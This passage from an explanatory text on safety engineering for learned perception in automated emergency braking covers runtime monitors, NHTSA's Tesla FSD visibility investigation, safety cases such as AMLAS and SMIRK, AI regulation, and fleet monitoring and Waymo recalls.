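Stricter targets also need more data. To promise an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the team needs at least 999 calibration pedestrians for each condition that needs its own guarantee. With fewer, the only threshold that satisfies the formula keeps "pedestrian" on every list.

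### Unusual inputs are not the same as errors

Much research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. But an unusual input doesn't always cause an error. The network may easily detect a pedestrian in a carnival costume but miss a man in a dark coat on an ordinary street at dusk.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 500 are unusual. The network gets 50 of the unusual images wrong, and 50 of the 9,500 ordinary ones. A perfect detector of unusual images would raise 500 alarms but catch only 50 of the 100 errors. The other 450 alarms would be for images the network got right.

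Even unusual images are hard to detect when they differ only subtly from the training images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many detection methods. On ImageNet photographs, one of the better methods reached an AUC of about 0.96 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 0.78 when they showed new classes similar to the known ones. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a monitor with an AUC of 0.78 would raise false alarms on about 40% of normal images if it were set to detect 80% of the unfamiliar ones.

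In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested how well monitors detect unusual images and how well they detect the network's errors. They found that very good results on unusual images could give a false impression of safety, and that the best monitor for unusual images was not necessarily the best for errors. They recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they reject. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on a range of error sources, including new classes and image corruption. The best method overall was the simplest, which uses the network's own highest probability as the measure of confidence.

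That result is consistent with the warning about confidence, because a signal can rank errors better than other signals do and still miss many of them. The experiments also used image classifiers, whereas in pedestrian detection the worst errors occur when the network fails to detect a person at all, so there may be no box whose confidence a monitor could check.

Detecting unusual inputs is still useful because it can show that a car has left its operating domain. Outside that domain, the test results no longer apply, even if the network is right. The braking team should therefore record two rates for each monitor: how often it detects unusual conditions, and how often it detects that the network has missed a pedestrian.

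### Tesla's visibility monitor

The clearest public case of a disputed monitor involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

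On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. By the time it closed in March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. That is too late for a driver who needs about three seconds to take over. Tesla's responses also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

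The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla concluded that the update, had it been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes. This does not mean that it would have prevented those three, and it might not have changed the other six.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. In a second summary with the same title, the agency estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists six more incidents for review. NHTSA was concerned about both the original monitor and the updated version, but did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency must upgrade a case to an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving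 crashes*, a Reuters report.

Nobody can calculate the monitor's detection rate from these crashes, because NHTSA selected cases where something had gone wrong and the public documents don't show how often the monitor warned drivers in time. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that it had been unable to identify all such crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling.

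NHTSA asked for much of the missing information on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It requested the thresholds and the counts of correct and false detections for two versions of the monitor, and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asked whether changes that reduced needless braking had made the system miss more real problems.

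Some of NHTSA's questions concern the driver. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and it asks Tesla to explain public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a system that relies on cameras. The request doesn't reveal what the document contains.

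Tesla was supposed to answer by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September, at Tesla's request, for eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes and on false braking. Tesla had requested confidentiality for the whole of an earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), so the new answers may never become public in full. The timeline of Tesla investigations in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October 2026, lists no recall or other outcome for this one.

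Tesla says the driver remains responsible. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the Model S owner's manual, warns that direct sun, fog and other causes of low visibility can significantly degrade performance, and that the driver must be ready to act at all times. Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting", a newer way of processing camera signals, eliminates the degradation from glare.

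Tesla also argues that the system is safe overall. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Even if accurate, these figures average over all conditions, so they don't show how the monitor performs in glare.

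NHTSA's investigation is still open. The agency has described concerns and an alleged defect but has not concluded that there is one, and it may close the case without asking for a recall. The manual's warning is a weak defence of the monitor, though, because the monitor is meant to alert drivers when a general warning has become urgent.

### Making the monitor independent

NHTSA's questions about training data suggest that at least part of Tesla's monitor is learned. A learned monitor can fail for the same reasons as the network it checks. If both were trained on few images with low sun, both may do badly in low sun. A monitor that uses the network's features can't detect anything those features leave out. It is also vulnerable to the kind of adaptive attack that has defeated detectors of altered images.

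Suppose the network is wrong once in 100 encounters and the monitor misses one problem in five. If the two fail independently, an undetected error occurs once in 500 encounters. If the monitor misses half of the network's actual errors because the same scenes are difficult for both, an undetected error occurs once in 200 encounters. Testing the monitor alone on a general collection of strange images would not reveal this difference.

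Designers make the monitor independent of the network mainly by giving it different information. The calculated position of the sun doesn't depend on the camera, and a radar echo from a road that looks empty is a reason to distrust the image. Where a simple rule is good enough, such as a limit on overexposed pixels, conventional code is preferable because it is easier to review. If the monitor has to be learned, a separate team can train it on separately collected data. The monitor should also run on its own processor, with a timer that triggers the fallback if it stops responding. Without the timer, a crashed monitor would look the same as one that has found no problem.

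The team then has to test the monitor on the network's real errors. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 250 errors. At one miss in 1,000 encounters, the camera network would produce that many in about 250,000 encounters, so the team has to look for errors where they are common, on rainy nights and in low sun. On a test track, the team can also cover the lens, spray it with water or shine a lamp into it, and measure how long the car takes to respond.

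## Making the safety case and meeting regulators' requirements

The braking team now has a hazard analysis, a threat analysis, test results and a monitor, but it still has to explain why these make the car safe enough to sell. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Paterson and colleagues note that standards and regulations already require safety cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control.

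### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car misses at most 1 in 1,000 encounters". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a car braking in all of 2,995 encounters on a test track supports the claim only if the track resembles customers' roads, so the argument has to give reasons to believe that it does.

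The team divides the claim about the whole car into smaller ones. The table lists them for customers' roads, where 10% of encounters happen in low sun. The figures are illustrative and come from the earlier examples. The last column gives the point at which an error in that row alone would push the total above the target of 10 misses in 10,000.

| Claim | Misses per 10,000 encounters | Evidence | The total exceeds 10 if |
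|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary light, camera and radar seldom miss the same person | 4.5 | Staged encounters with both sensors | More than about 5% of each sensor's misses have shared causes, instead of 4% |
| The monitor recognises 80% of low-sun encounters in time | 2.0 | Track tests in low sun | It recognises fewer than about 69% |
| After slowing down for low sun, the car fails in 1 of 500 encounters | 1.6 | Braking tests at the lower speed | It fails in more than about 1 of 320 |
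| Brakes, power supply and processors seldom fail | 1.0 | Hardware failure analysis | They fail almost twice as often |
| Total | 9.1 | | |

The car narrowly meets its target. Even if every row is correct, its miss rate exceeds the target once low sun accounts for more than about 13% of encounters, and small errors in several rows could also push it over. At 9.1 misses in 10,000, the car would have only about a 7% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss, so the team should plan a much longer test or improve the car.

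Many engineers draw the safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the context in which a claim holds. They can start from a pattern, a ready-made argument with blanks to fill in. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. For instance, a pattern written for a car with an attentive driver may assume that someone will brake if the network doesn't, which would be false for a car without a driver.

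### The six stages of AMLAS

The data requirements for the road-sign network described earlier came from AMLAS, a University of York method. It sets out six stages for building the safety case for a learned component alongside its development.

| Stage | What the team must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in terms that developers can train and test for, and evidence that the translation is right |
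| 3. Data | Data requirements with reasons, separate sets for development, internal tests and verification, a record of their origin, and the results of checks |
| 4. Training | The trained network, a log of design choices and the internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and a log of the tests |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system in realistic scenarios, and a log of the component's errors |

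Each stage ends with a written argument of its own, and a bad result can send the team back to an earlier stage.

In the first stage of the road-sign example, the team decides how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing that by the number of stop signs the car passes in that distance gives the allowed chance of missing any one of them. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the team can then work out in what share of those images the network has to find it. Paterson and colleagues arrive at 95% of images taken within 80 metres. They also allow the network to report a stop sign that isn't there in less than 1% of images, and require it to place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

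The second stage converts these requirements into a score for the network, which is easy to get wrong. A limit of false detections in 1% of images, for example, would still allow hundreds an hour, so it is safe only if the software that receives the detections ignores isolated ones. Teams can check this conversion by expert review or by simulating a car whose network meets the requirements.

AMLAS applies mainly to networks that learn from labelled examples before release. It assumes that the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle has already found the right requirements. It also leaves the team and its assessors to decide how much evidence is enough.

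### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a system much like the invented car. SMIRK is open-source emergency braking software that runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They published the program, the data and the full safety argument, so anyone can check their work.

SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A version of the object detector YOLO with about 7.5 million weights then decides whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few rules check whether the detection is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the object passes every check. The invented car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, so SMIRK is less likely to brake needlessly but more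 likely to miss someone. This fits SMIRK's hazard analysis, according to which a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but has no chance to counteract needless braking.

The operating domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. Even for this narrow domain, the safety case needed all 34 documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

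The simulator supplied eight human figures, and each followed 616 paths across or along the road. The developers used three figures for training and two for their own tests, and kept three for verification. They also included simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake. Engineers from a partner company that had not developed the network ran the verification on 208,884 images.

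| Requirement | Stated limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

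The first row makes the network look worse than it is, because the total includes images without a pedestrian. The network alone detected the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one, and the network with the monitor did so in 98.0%.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs images poorly when they are unlike its training data, so a large error raises an alarm. SMIRK needs the monitor because the detection network alone produced twice as many false detections as the requirement allows. With the monitor, the system rejected every simple shape.

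Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it always began braking at the first possible moment, but it still hit two pedestrians who started only 15 and 20 metres away. In one collision the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second, and in the other it barely slowed.

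Borg and colleagues acknowledge many limits. The simulated scenes have almost no variety apart from moving clouds, so they contain few things the network could mistake for a person. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The monitor is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK switches it off for objects less than 10 metres away. With the monitor, the system detected only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, because ISO 21448 does not cover them. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the records of which company contributed what.

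### How to attack a safety case

A reviewer can begin by looking for unsupported steps. SMIRK's 93% detection requirement comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it worked for their system, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. The requirements also cover only single images and short sequences, while a pedestrian's safety depends on the whole encounter. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly. One wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking for the rest of the encounter, which a per-image miss rate does not show.

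The reviewer should also compare every result with the requirement as originally written. SMIRK's requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss in five images, so at most 1% may fail. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences fail, which is marked as a pass in the results table because the limit there is 3%, but does not meet the original requirement.

An average can hide a failure on one type of pedestrian. Within 50 metres, the monitor raised the number of images with missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues looked closely at children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that the system met its limits for them. But their breakdown shows that 2,546 of the 2,762 misses the monitor added at all distances involved a construction worker, the only adult male in the verification set. If each of the three pedestrian figures appears in about a third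 of the images, the system missed the worker in roughly 9% of his images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit.

The training images contained no construction workers, so the monitor probably rejected the worker as an unfamiliar figure, as its designers intended. But SMIRK does not brake when the monitor rejects a figure. The worker also appeared in four of the original system tests, and the car avoided him each time, so the image results do not prove that it would hit him. They do show that 208,884 images are much weaker evidence than they seem when they include only three people.

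For each claim, the reviewer can also write down what would make it false, which safety engineers call a defeater. One defeater for the braking car's first claim is a condition that blinds both sensors and never occurred in the tests, such as wet snow on the front of the car. The team has to show that the condition can't arise in the operating domain, that the car handles it, or that it is rare enough to ignore. If the team can't show any of these, it has to weaken the claim or change the design.

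Finally, the evidence must describe the version that people will use. SMIRK's miss rate is 0.18% for the network alone but 3.2% for the whole system, which includes the monitor. For the braking car, a reviewer would compare the hash of the weights in the test report with the hash of the file in the car. The detection threshold, the camera's image processing and the processor's number format must also match, since any of them can change the output. Lee and colleagues point out that this check is hard when a system depends on another company's model, because the supplier may update it without notice.

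### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety-case format encourages mistakes. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

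The usual example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. A competent safety case would probably have revealed the danger.

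Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to change how their writers thought. Other defenders have tried to build doubt into the method through eliminative argumentation, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. In this approach, confidence in a claim grows only as the team identifies reasons for doubt and removes them. Defenders also argue that an engineer who fills in a checklist can be just as biased, while a written argument at least gives a critic specific steps to challenge.

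SMIRK gives some support to both sides. Its developers formally inspected the requirements and the data specification and used a separate verification team, but still accepted a result that broke a stated limit. However, because the argument and the numbers are public, an outsider can find the problem in an afternoon. Controlled comparisons provide little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. The braking team should therefore appoint reviewers to try to refute the safety case, and give them access to the raw results.

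### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Even a very good safety case does not give a company permission to sell its product. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The text of the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and adversarial inputs. It does not specify which attacks a system must withstand, a perturbation budget or a minimum score.

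*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between legal and technical language. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both natural changes and attacks, but the Act covers errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. A developer who reports a single "robustness score" may therefore have covered only one of the two duties. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually supply some of the missing detail.

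These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Leaseurope, 2026). The first date applies to companies that sell AI safety components for water or electricity supplies, and the second to makers of many medical devices.

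Article 15 will not apply directly to the braking car. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act instead requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those sectors. The amendment's full title, given in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026), shows that it also changes the EU's aviation and machinery regulations.

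### EASA's proposal for aviation

In aviation, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, and EASA wants a framework that it can later extend to other areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and a second proposal with rules for individual areas of aviation was due to follow.

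In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains what evidence it expects from applicants. They should state what the system is for and what it should not do, and show how it performs in normal, abnormal and rare conditions. They should also explain how they chose and labelled the data, and whether the human role is realistic. EASA says that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. For example, if someone fully and independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool itself may need no approval.

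EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its Concept Paper, which contains technical guidance, and accepted comments until 12 August 2026. The draft extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations where the human user may be remote or absent. Neither document is binding.

### Cars, medical devices, railways and nuclear plants

For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence on requirements, data, training, testing and operation. Following it is voluntary, but to sell the braking car in Europe, the company must meet UN Regulation 152, which includes braking tests with a pedestrian dummy, and UN Regulation 155, which requires a system for managing cybersecurity.

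ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI in safety functions. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, still in draft, is meant to turn the ideas in that report into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. The series will be voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

EU and US law both require approval for medical devices, though many low-risk devices need no outside review. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices describe their data, report performance for relevant patient groups and consider threats such as poisoning and adversarial inputs. US law also requires makers of connected devices to submit a cybersecurity plan.

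EU Regulation 402/2013 requires an independent body to assess significant changes to a railway, and is one of the few laws with numerical targets. If a technical failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident with many victims, developers can stop reducing the risk once they show that the failure happens no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. For failures that could kill only very few people, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

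Operators of nuclear plants in Britain must produce safety cases as a condition of their licences, and show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Adelard's March 2026 report on AI, commissioned by the nuclear regulator, may influence how inspectors judge those cases, but it is research and creates no new duty.

| Legal force in late 2026 | Texts |
|---|---|
| Binding and applicable now | UN Regulations 152 and 155 for cars in the EU; medical-device laws; EU Regulation 402/2013; British nuclear licence conditions |
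| Binding, but not yet applicable | Article 15 of the EU AI Act |
| Voluntary standards, guidance and research | ISO/PAS 8800; ISO/IEC TR 5469; the FDA's guidance; Adelard's report |
| Drafts | NPA 2025-07; the third issue of EASA's Concept Paper; ISO/IEC TS 22440 |

### Who decides what is safe enough

The texts differ more in who makes the decisions than in the kinds of evidence they ask for.

| Text | Who sets the acceptable failure rate | Testing against attacks | Independent check |
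|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | The developer, who must declare the accuracy | Protective measures where appropriate, but no set test | None for most stand-alone systems, including critical infrastructure; an outside body for many products |
| EASA's framework | Existing aviation safety rules | Evidence on robustness and cyber threats | The aviation authority |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The carmaker, from its vehicle safety requirements | No set test | Depends on the approval rules for the car |
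| FDA guidance | The manufacturer proposes and the FDA judges | Asks manufacturers to consider AI-specific threats | The FDA, for most higher-risk devices |
| EU Regulation 402/2013 | The regulation itself, for some failures | None specified | An independent assessment body, for significant changes |
| British nuclear licensing | The operator justifies it and the regulator judges | Comes under separate security rules | The regulator |

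Aviation has numerical targets too. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes treats a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Such targets apply to a function of the whole machine. They don't specify how often a neural network inside it may be wrong, or how large a change to its input the network has to tolerate.

None of the binding rules in the table sets a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy under attack. A single limit would not work for every system, because one suitable for a road camera would make no sense for a heart monitor. But without set limits, two developers can both claim an "appropriate" level of robustness after very different tests, and an assessor has little basis for rejecting the weaker claim.

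The braking team therefore has to set its own limit and defend it. It could claim that its testers, with full knowledge of the network, cannot devise a printed sheet of up to 60 cm by 60 cm that makes the complete car miss more than 1 in 100 pedestrians beside the sheet. That miss rate is ten times the target for ordinary encounters, so the team would also have to explain why such sheets will be rare, or how quickly it would find and remove one. An assessor can check the claim even if they reject the explanation.

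## Updating the system and learning from failures in service

The safety case for a car with automatic braking describes one version of the car and the roads the manufacturer expected it to use. After the sale, customers drive in conditions the manufacturer never tested, cities rebuild their streets, and the manufacturer updates the software. The manufacturer therefore has to collect evidence from cars in use, investigate failures, and show after each change that the car is still safe enough.

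A large fleet supplies evidence quickly. Suppose customers drive 100,000 of these cars for an hour a day. At one encounter per thousand hours, the fleet has 100 encounters a day, and in a month it matches the number in the shortest acceptance test. At 9.1 misses in 10,000 encounters, a car also fails to brake for someone about every 11 days.

### What the car has to record

A car's camera with 4 million pixels that takes 10 colour images a second produces about 430 gigabytes an hour before compression. The car can't store all of that, so it keeps the last half-minute in memory and saves it when something suggests a problem, such as an emergency stop, a monitor alarm, a disagreement between camera and radar, or a driver braking hard while both sensors report an empty road. Near misses like the last one are worth studying because they are more common than collisions and often have the same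 causes.

If both sensors miss a pedestrian who jumps out of the way, and the driver notices nothing, none of these triggers saves the recording. The company should therefore also save clips at random moments and have people check them. Random clips also show how common each condition is, which triggered recordings can't do because they over-represent difficult scenes.

To reconstruct an incident, investigators need more than the video.

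| Record | What investigators use it for |
|---|---|
| Camera and radar data from before any processing | Running the same input through the network again |
| The network's scores, the threshold and the monitor's alarms | Telling a missed pedestrian from one the car detected and ignored |
| Braking commands, brake pressure and speed | Telling a wrong command from a brake failure |
| Warnings and the driver's actions | Finding out whether the driver had time to react |
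| Hash of the weights, and versions of other software, maps and settings | Rebuilding the exact system that was running |
| Messages to and from remote staff, with the images they saw | Separating human errors from the system's errors |

All of these need a common clock, since at 50 km/h a timing error of 0.2 seconds misplaces the car by almost 3 metres. The crash recorders in most new cars store a few seconds of speed and braking data, but not what a network detected.

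An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why the messages matter. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a person in Michigan had answered "No". From the street, the failure looked like a software error. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

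### Tracking drift

Drift is a gradual distribution shift, and the team can often detect it before the miss rate visibly rises. The safety case assumes that 10% of encounters happen in low sun, and the car exceeds its target if the share rises above about 13%. The car can calculate the sun's position, so nobody has to label images to measure this share. A random sample of 1,000 encounters estimates it to within about 2 percentage points, enough to detect a rise from 10% to 13%. The team would need about 40,000 encounters to detect a rise in the miss rate itself from 9 to 12 in 10,000, and people would have to check each one for a miss.

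The team can detect a change that doesn't show in the images, such as worn tyres, by comparing the braking the car commanded with the braking it achieved.

Too many alarms are also a problem in drift tracking. If the team checks 50 measures every week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will investigate two or three false alarms a week. It should therefore set tighter limits for the measures the safety case depends on most.

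### Why retraining differs from patching

If the recordings show that the camera network often misses people pushing bicycles, the team first has to find out why. It has to correct the labels if annotators labelled such people as cyclists, and collect more images if the training set contains few of them. Retraining the network may not help if it detected them but the monitor rejected the detections.

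In this illustrative case, the team then retrains the network and tests both versions on the same 100,000 encounters. The old version misses 100 people and the new one misses 80. The new version detects 50 of the people the old one missed, but misses 30 the old one detected. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3 times in 100, so the improvement is probably real. But if most of the 30 are wheelchair users, the update has lowered the overall miss rate while shifting risk from other people to wheelchair users.

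Machine learning researchers call these new errors negative flips. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan and colleagues (2021) proposed training the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples the old one got right. This makes negative flips less common but doesn't eliminate them, and a new network that imitates the old one too closely may keep some of the old one's mistakes.

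A regression set helps to find such errors before release. It is a fixed collection of cases that the team runs on every new version, including past failures and dangerous situations from the hazard analysis. As with other test data, the team shouldn't train on these cases, so for each known failure it needs some recordings for training and others, from different streets and people, for the regression set.

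A regression set contains only situations that somebody thought to include, so the team also needs a fresh random sample. It can save work by running the old and new networks side by side in shadow mode and checking only the encounters where they disagree. In the example, the team would check 80 encounters instead of 100,000, but it would not find the 50 people that both versions miss.

A weakness to adversarial inputs may have no complete fix. If someone reports a poster that stops a car's camera system from detecting pedestrians, the manufacturer can train the network on photographs of it. But an attacker with an updated car can search for another poster that fools the new network. The manufacturer should retrain the network if that helps, get the poster removed, and check that the radar still detects people beside the poster.

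### Staged release and a way back

A staged release can reveal errors that the tests didn't catch, but mostly common ones. Suppose the company first sends an update to 1% of its fleet, or 1,000 cars. Together, these cars drive 1,000 hours and have about one encounter a day. If the update has raised the miss rate to 1 in 100, the company will wait about 100 days, on average, for the first miss.

Needless braking shows up much sooner. At two needless stops per 10,000 hours, the 1,000 cars normally have about three in two weeks. If the update makes needless stops ten times as common, the cars have 28 in the same period. The team can therefore rely on a staged release to find a large increase in needless braking, but it has to look for missed pedestrians on the test track before release.

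The company also needs a way to return cars to the old version. Cars should refuse older files for security reasons, so the company can sign the old network again under a new, higher version number. It should also restore the threshold and monitor that were used with that network, because those chosen for one network may not suit another. Going back restores every fault that the update corrected, so the team has to decide which version is less dangerous.

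### Three Waymo recalls

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report, even if it can correct the defect with a software update. Waymo's reports give unusually detailed timelines. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* cover Waymo defects involving school buses (25E084, 2025), flooded roads (26E026, 2026) and freeway construction zones (26E035, 2026). Waymo does not attribute any of these defects to a neural network.

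| | School buses | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Trigger | On 22 September 2025, a car slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its stop arm was out | On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and kept going at reduced speed | Six entries into closed zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May |
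| Fault or cause as stated | After a change in how it predicted other road users' behaviour, the system wrongly concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle | On faster roads, the system might slow but not stop for floodwater | The system put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
| Interim restriction | None reported | Same day, through weather controls and maps | Freeway restrictions after the April events and again from 19 May |
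| Remedy | Software, installed 5 to 17 November | Still in development when Waymo filed in May | Software, installed 16 to 29 June |
| Time from first listed event to full installation | 56 days | No final remedy in the May filing | 79 days |
| Recurrence | Further violations after the update | Cars stuck in floodwater on 20 May | Three cars in a closed zone on 5 November |

The school-bus fault in Waymo's cars began with an update released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what others would do. Combined with an older feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, the new predictions caused cars to pass stopped buses. Testing the predictions on their own might not have revealed the problem.

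A small staged release would probably have missed the fault too. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. When it opened its investigation, NHTSA (2025) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so 1% of the fleet would need more than a year, on average, to receive one. Engineers can find violations that police never see, and Waymo discovered the first known event through its own monitoring. Even so, engineers could have looked for the fault faster by staging encounters with a school bus on a test track.

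Waymo's November 2025 update did not end the violations. The Austin school district had reported a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo installed the update on every car.

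The violations after the update show that it didn't remove every cause, but they don't show that it had no effect. The period after the update lasted about a year, compared with about two months before it, and the fleet was growing. To judge the update, NHTSA would need the number of school-bus encounters in each period. At least one later violation also involved a wrong answer from a person. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

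### Restricting operation or changing behaviour

Waymo restricted driving near likely floods on the day of the first incident, but took weeks to change how its cars behaved around buses and construction zones. A restriction is quicker to introduce because it keeps the car out of a dangerous situation without changing how it drives elsewhere, so most of the existing evidence still applies. A change in behaviour needs new evidence that it corrects the fault and causes no others. Showing that the car makes no more than 1 error in 1,000 school-bus encounters, for example, would take about 3,000 encounters without an error, as with pedestrians. In the filing, Waymo reports that it validated its school-bus update successfully, but gives no test figures.

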